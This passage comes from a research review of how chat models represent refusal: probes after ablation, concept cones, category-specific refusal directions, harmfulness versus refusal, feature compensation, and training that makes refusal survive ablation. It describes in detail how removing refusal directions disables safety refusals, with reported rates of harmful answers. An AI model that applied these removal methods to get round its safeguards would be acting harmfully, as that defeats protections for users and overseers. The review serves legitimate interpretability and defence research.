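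### Interventions that work through a dormant pathway

The opposite error is also possible, because an intervention on a direction can change the output even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

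Only the third unit passes the input to the output. The first is disconnected because the output ignores it, and the second is dormant because it affects the output but is always 0. The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) lies halfway between the first two units. Replacing the projection onto v for input 1 with the projection for input 5 changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention passed variation from the disconnected unit to the dormant unit, which makes it look as if v carries the input.

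Ablation has the same problem. Projecting out v turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output becomes 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The output also becomes 0 for every other input, so v appears necessary even though the network's only working path runs through the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. They trained a direction inside one MLP to control whether the model treats the correct name as coming first or second in the sentence. Swapping the projection onto this direction between sentences reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping the MLP's entire activation slightly increased the preference.

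A direction in the residual stream, by contrast, reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually came to favour the wrong name. After a similar correction, the reduction was still 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it. They also found no part of the stream that all later components ignore.

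In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as ordinary facts about representations spread over many units. They also show that the third unit in the small network fails the same test, although it clearly carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only that part to replace input 1 with input 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

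This counterexample depends on not rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one. With that rescaling, which Makelov and colleagues used in their code, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction v then passes the test too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output. The small network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues count the MLP result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why swapping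 the whole MLP activation had no such effect. This is good evidence that the direction doesn't reflect what the MLP normally does, whether or not one calls it an illusion.

### Directions removed at every layer of a chat model

Unlike the refusal experiments, *Refit the Probe* ablated models of at most 410 million parameters and intervened at one layer at a time. More importantly, it removed the directions of trained probes, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed a difference between averages. The theorem in LEACE implies that, after their ablation, a new linear probe should do little better than chance at the layer and token position where they computed that difference, at least on similar prompts.

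Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, ran a test of this kind on four small chat models. He summarized each prompt by the highest value that each entry of the residual stream reached at any token. He then projected out the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts and trained a new probe on what remained. On average, the probe had a 0.598 probability of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. The figure was 0.516 for Qwen2.5 and 0.540 for Qwen3.5. Measured in this one way, most of the linear signal lay along a single direction.

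But the result was different for released models whose refusal direction others had removed. With the same way of summarizing prompts, new probes detected harmful intent as well as in the original chat models, to within 0.003. The refusal direction comes from the last token of a formatted prompt. Removing it left the information readable from the rest of the prompt, so whether the information appears to survive depends on which part of the prompt the probe reads.

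*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also trained new probes after an ablation. It removed the refusal direction from what one layer writes in each of three chat models. This eliminated refusal in two of them and halved it in the third, while the new probes still identified moral content with perfect accuracy in all three. However, the probes tested for moral content rather than refusal, which the ablation targeted. In OLMo, the removed direction barely overlapped with the directions for moral content, so removing it could hardly have erased them.

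These results suggest that chat models can stop refusing while still representing much of the same information about a request. The results don't show whether the remaining information could still produce a refusal. A better test would keep the direction removed at every layer and token position while training new linear and nonlinear probes at each one. The test prompts should come from different sources than the training prompts, so that the probes can't succeed by recognizing one dataset's style.

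If the probes succeed, the next step is to test whether the model can use the information they detect. One could strengthen the surviving signal with the refusal direction still removed, and compare the result with equally large changes along random directions. Removing the signal as well would reveal little, because the ablated model already refuses almost nothing. If refusals returned only when the surviving signal was strengthened, the model would have a second route to refusal that is too weak to work by itself. If they did not return, the model would probably still represent harm but lack a working connection from that information to refusal.

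## Testing whether refusal depends on more than one direction

Since 2024, researchers have found many directions that affect refusal. Two directions can both affect refusal without either being a spare copy of the other, so these findings don't by themselves show that redundancy reappears when we ablate directions instead of heads. The table compares spare copies with three other possibilities.

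| How two directions relate to refusal | Removing one | Removing both | Adding one to a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each carries a full copy of the signal | Refusal continues | Refusal stops | Causes refusal |
| The model needs both signals | Refusal stops | Refusal stops | Has no effect |
| Each serves a different kind of request | Refusal stops for one kind | Refusal stops for both kinds | Causes refusal |
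| Both overlap with the one direction that the model reads | Refusal stops if the overlap is large enough | Refusal is more likely to stop | Causes refusal |

Only the first possibility is redundancy. In the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, removing one direction nearly eliminated refusal of harmful requests. Any other copy must therefore have been too weak to sustain refusal or have overlapped with the removed direction.

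### Concept cones

Arditi and colleagues calculated their direction from average activations. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used optimization to search for directions with three properties: adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely, removing it stops refusal, and removing it hardly changes answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of such directions, which they call concept cones.

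A concept cone contains every direction that one can make by combining perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N with weights that are zero or positive:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. The weights cannot be negative because negative weights could make parts of the combination work against refusal. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it and removed each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone had less effect as the number of dimensions grew. This decline was faster in smaller Qwen models, perhaps because their residual streams have fewer dimensions (1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion one).

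A cone is not evidence that the network holds spare copies of the refusal signal. If b₁ and b₂ each carried a full copy, removing b₁ alone would leave refusal intact, so b₁ would not qualify for the cone.

A model could have a cone even if it reads only one direction. Suppose that direction lies halfway between b₁ and b₂. Its dot product with each is 0.71, so by the earlier formula for overlapping directions, removing either one leaves half of the signal. If refusal requires more than half, removing either one stops it, even though b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular. With N vectors and the true direction at the centre of the cone, removing one vector leaves 1 − 1/N of the signal, which is 80% for N = 5. Directions at the edge of a cone should then work less well as the cone gains dimensions, which is what Wollschläger and colleagues found.

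There is some evidence that directions in the cone have different effects. In Gemma-2-2B, removing different directions stopped the model from refusing partly different sets of requests. Trying a few directions, one at a time, overcame more refusals than randomly sampling the same number of answers with a single direction removed. This advantage disappeared with many attempts.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

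Removing a direction v doesn't change the projection onto a perpendicular direction r at the point of removal, but it can change that projection in later layers. Suppose an early layer writes 4 along v, and a later neuron reads that amount and writes half of it along r. Removing v before the neuron reads it lowers the amount along r by 2. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction between the refusal direction calculated from averages and another they found perpendicular to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

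They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x_l be the activation after layer l in the intact model, and x_l(−μ) the activation there when μ is removed at every layer. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(x_l, λ) = cos(x_l(−μ), λ) and cos(x_l, μ) = cos(x_l(−λ), μ)

The cosine is the projection divided by the activation's length, so it can change even if the projection does not. For example, setting the first entry of (3, 4) to zero raises the cosine with the second axis from 0.8 to 1, although the projection stays at 4. This matters less in a large residual stream, where one direction usually accounts for little of the length.

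In their search, Wollschläger and colleagues penalized violations of the condition, measured at the last token of harmful requests. They found several directions that were approximately independent of one another and of the direction calculated from averages. Removing any one of them reduced refusal more than removing a random direction did, but the effect weakened as they required more directions. They suggest that each added condition made the search harder, or that a model has only a limited number of such directions.

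When the researchers removed the independent directions from Gemma-2-2B together, refusal fell further with each added direction, but only slightly after the fourth. They conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms. Partial effects would be expected to accumulate this way if each direction carried a share of the signal. Finding backups would require checking whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, as it did for the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small.

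Even if two directions are representationally independent, a later component could read both and write its result along a third. Refusal would then still pass through a single direction at that point.

Some directions affect the output only because an intervention activates a dormant pathway. To check whether this was true of the first independent direction, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for input text that lowers the amount along it. They found such text, so input text alone can change the amount along this direction. With this text, the model stopped refusing in 36% of cases, about as often as when they removed the direction. But the search also favoured text that stops refusal in any other way, so the change along this direction may not be why the model stopped refusing.

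### Refusals for different reasons

Chat models also decline harmless requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Four others cover requests that treat the model as a person, exceed its abilities, lack necessary information or have no definite answer. The last covers harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each category, they subtracted the average activation on ordinary requests from the average on requests that the model should decline.

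In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and was highest between the directions for hate speech and help with crimes. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because directions calculated from different prompts in the same category had average similarities above 0.95.

Two refusal directions can have a cosine of 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and for the harmless pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5. The angle is therefore weak evidence about whether the two refusals share a mechanism.

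Joad and colleagues next added each direction at one layer and tested the result on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the intact model refused half of each. At full strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each set. All but one had similar effects in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The direction for incomplete requests raised refusal to only 65–70% in Llama and did not raise it in Qwen.

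The directions differed more in how the model refused. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities, Gemma's refusals all cited its limitations as an AI, even for harmful requests. When they added the direction for incomplete requests, most replies treated the request as unclear.

The similar refusal rates are partly a ceiling effect. At 60% of full strength, the directions for the four categories unrelated to safety made Gemma refuse 47–71% of harmless prompts, while the other seven made it refuse 96–100%. At full strength, nearly all the rates were too close to 100% to show such differences.

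Removing a direction gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues calculated one direction from safety refusals and removed it at every layer. The table shows how often each model still refused prompts from each category.

| Category | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Exceeds the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Has no determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
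| Lacks necessary information | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| The other seven categories | 0–15% | 2–43% | 0–17% |

The figures for Gemma are the easiest to interpret because the intact model refused all these prompts. One direction accounts for nearly all of Gemma's safety refusals and slightly more than half of its other refusals. Joad and colleagues reused the same prompts for Llama and Qwen, which may not have refused all of them when intact.

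The remaining refusals probably depend partly on other directions, which serve different kinds of request rather than acting as backups for the same request. Some of these refusals may not need a refusal mechanism at all, since a model cannot transcribe a recording it has not received.

Two directions can have the same effect when added, even if they cause refusals of different requests. Suppose that harmful requests produce a signal of 6 along direction r, incomplete requests produce a signal of 6 along direction s, and the model refuses if either signal reaches 3. Adding 6 along either direction makes the model refuse a harmless request, but removing r stops only the refusals of harmful requests.

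Addition also works better than removal when the direction is badly estimated. Let v be an estimate whose dot product with the true direction r is 0.5. Adding 100 along v adds 50 along r, which may be enough to cause a refusal. But removing v leaves 75% of the signal along r, which may also be enough to cause one. Such an estimate can pass the addition test and fail the removal test even if the model has only one refusal direction.

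This may explain why removing any one of the 11 directions from Gemma stopped at most 14% of its refusals on a test set that combined all the categories, although adding any one of them made it refuse almost everything. Even removing the direction calculated from one set of general safety prompts stopped less than 2% of refusals, far fewer than removing the safety direction in the table above. The prompts used to calculate a direction can therefore matter a great deal, and a failed removal is weak evidence that the model has another way to produce refusals.

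Joad and colleagues also calculated directions from prompts drawn from all 11 categories. In their main results, they report that such a mixed direction stopped 70–87% of refusals, depending on the model, and they infer that different refusals share a substantial component. But those figures match the appendix's results for directions calculated from other selections of prompts. The appendix gives averages of 27–46% for the mixed selections.

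In Gemma, this is still well above the 14% for the best single category. But in one set of runs it stopped an average of 57% of refusals in the seven categories related to safety and only 16% in the other four. In Llama and Qwen, the best single-category direction did at least as well as the average mixed one. So there is some evidence for a common component, but it is weaker than the main results suggest.

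*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* supports a partial overlap between the two kinds of refusal. It found a dominant direction for both, but representations derived from safety refusals transferred to refusals for lack of knowledge better than the other way around. It describes refusal as a common commitment to decline that then takes a form specific to the reason.

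Directions can also appear unrelated because researchers compare them at the wrong layer. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that at layer 30 the refusal direction for Bashkir was almost perpendicular to the English one and had almost no effect on English refusals. But the Bashkir signal peaked later, around layers 35 to 40. The two languages may therefore differ partly in which layers compute refusal, as well as in the direction the model uses.

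### Harmfulness and refusal

Two directions can also represent successive steps towards a refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) compared activations at the last token of a request with those at the last token before the model's reply. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models, activations at the end of the request mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly accepted or refused it. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model refused.

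Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests could cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

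To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

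The harmfulness direction therefore affects how the model classifies a request. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is also a typical way to refuse. Adding that direction could make the word "No" more likely and hide any change in the model's assessment of harm.

The most natural explanation is a chain, in which a signal about harm leads to a signal to refuse. Neither signal backs up the other, so blocking the second stops refusal but leaves the information about harm in place. This fits the refitted-probe tests, in which models could stop refusing and still represent much of the same information about a request. It also fits an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests and the harmfulness signal barely changed.

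They also found that harmfulness directions varied more between types of risk than refusal directions did. This is compatible with the results of Joad and colleagues, whose six directions for safety and content policy had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.92 with each other. The lowest similarities in their study mostly involved refusals for other reasons.

### Features that become active after an ablation

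McGrath and colleagues, who described the Hydra effect in whole layers, left open whether models also compensate for the loss of individual features. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found signs of such compensation in refusal. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has its own direction.

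They tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 861 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they searched the features close to the refusal direction for a small set whose removal stopped the model from refusing. After these removals, Gemma gave harmful answers to 33% of the prompts and Llama to 70%. When they instead removed the same number of random active features, Gemma gave harmful answers to five prompts and Llama to none.

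Of the features Prakash and colleagues had selected, 77 of Llama's 110 and 1,656 of Gemma's 2,538 were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Removing an inactive feature should have no effect, but when the researchers removed only the active features, the number of prompts that received harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Recordings of the activations confirmed that some inactive features became active once the others were removed.

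This is evidence that a model can compensate for losing features as well as layers, but where the features became active raises doubts about their role. In Llama, 74% became active on prompt-format tokens, and about 97% of those on the token that marks the start of the text. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the first token are the same for every request. A feature that becomes active there is therefore responding to the ablation, not to harmful content in the request. It may still affect refusal, because later tokens attend to the first one, but it could be a side effect of the ablation rather than a backup.

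The evidence from Gemma is somewhat better. The features were active on a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of their activity on the first token. When Prakash and colleagues artificially activated these features on harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as dangerous or refused to discuss it, so the features have some connection with refusal.

Refusal can have backups among its features and still depend on one direction. Prakash and colleagues selected candidate features whose directions were close to the refusal direction, so if one becomes active after an ablation, part of what it writes lies along that direction. Projecting the direction out at every layer removes that part, just as it removed the output of backup head D in the worked example.

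Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to investigate why adding different directions has such similar effects. In each of three layers of Gemma, they listed the 1,000 features per category that best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Nearly 900 features appeared in all 11 lists, which suggests that different refusals have a common core. But ten features per category were enough to steer the model, and much of the overlap in lists this long could consist of features that barely distinguish the two groups.

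A feature can also be active during refusals without causing them. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied refusals in which Qwen3-1.7B replies that it lacks the information to answer a question. A direction that distinguishes these replies from wrong answers corresponds to several features, including ones for hedging, apology, formal language and the opening word "As" (in phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff"). Adding the opening-word feature made all 30 previously wrong answers begin like refusals, but adding the apology feature at similar strengths never produced an apology.

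Kazei fully tested only the opening-word feature, and did so by adding it, so the experiment does not show that refusal needs this feature or that the others are redundant. Kazei also intervened after the last layer, where some direction can always make a given first word more likely. When Kazei added a direction from a probe, only about a third of the replies that began like refusals ended as refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing any activations gave about the same rate, so the result mainly concerns how a refusal begins. Three directions at angles of 50 to 81 degrees to one another all had this effect, so adding very different directions again gave similar results.

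### Creating redundancy through training

Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that the many refusal directions in ordinary chat models are not functionally redundant, because removing one is enough to disable refusal. They therefore tried to create redundancy through training.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains a model to keep refusing with one refusal direction removed. The direction stays fixed throughout training because recalculated directions proved unstable. Coalson and Hong instead worked in ten rounds. In each round, they found a refusal direction in the current model, removed it and all the directions from earlier rounds at every layer and token position, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without them. They also trained it to keep its original answers to harmless requests. For comparison,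 they trained a second version with only the latest direction removed in each round.

| Test on Llama-3-8B | All earlier directions missing in training | Only the latest direction missing in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered with no directions removed | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered with all ten removed | 1% | 97% |
| Directions that reduce answers to harmless requests below 80% when added | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
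| Directions that reduce them below 10% when added | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The two versions look similar when tested by addition, since each has several directions that can cause refusal. Removing all ten directions shows that only one version can refuse without them. That version does not refuse everything, since it answered 92% of harmless requests designed to sound dangerous, compared with 98% before training.

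Training can therefore give a model a second channel for refusal. But the 1% does not show that each of the ten directions is a working backup. The last round trained the model to refuse with all ten missing, so it must rely on something else to refuse then. The directions from the last five rounds were also almost absent from the activations on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have led the model to encode refusal nonlinearly.

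Other training experiments make this plausible. Fel and colleagues found that training against a concept's direction can move the concept to another direction, erase it from the layer or leave it in a nonlinear form. In most of their settings, a new linear probe could still recover the concept. A similar search in the trained Llama model, with all ten directions removed, could show whether refusal now depends on an eleventh direction or no longer depends on any single direction.
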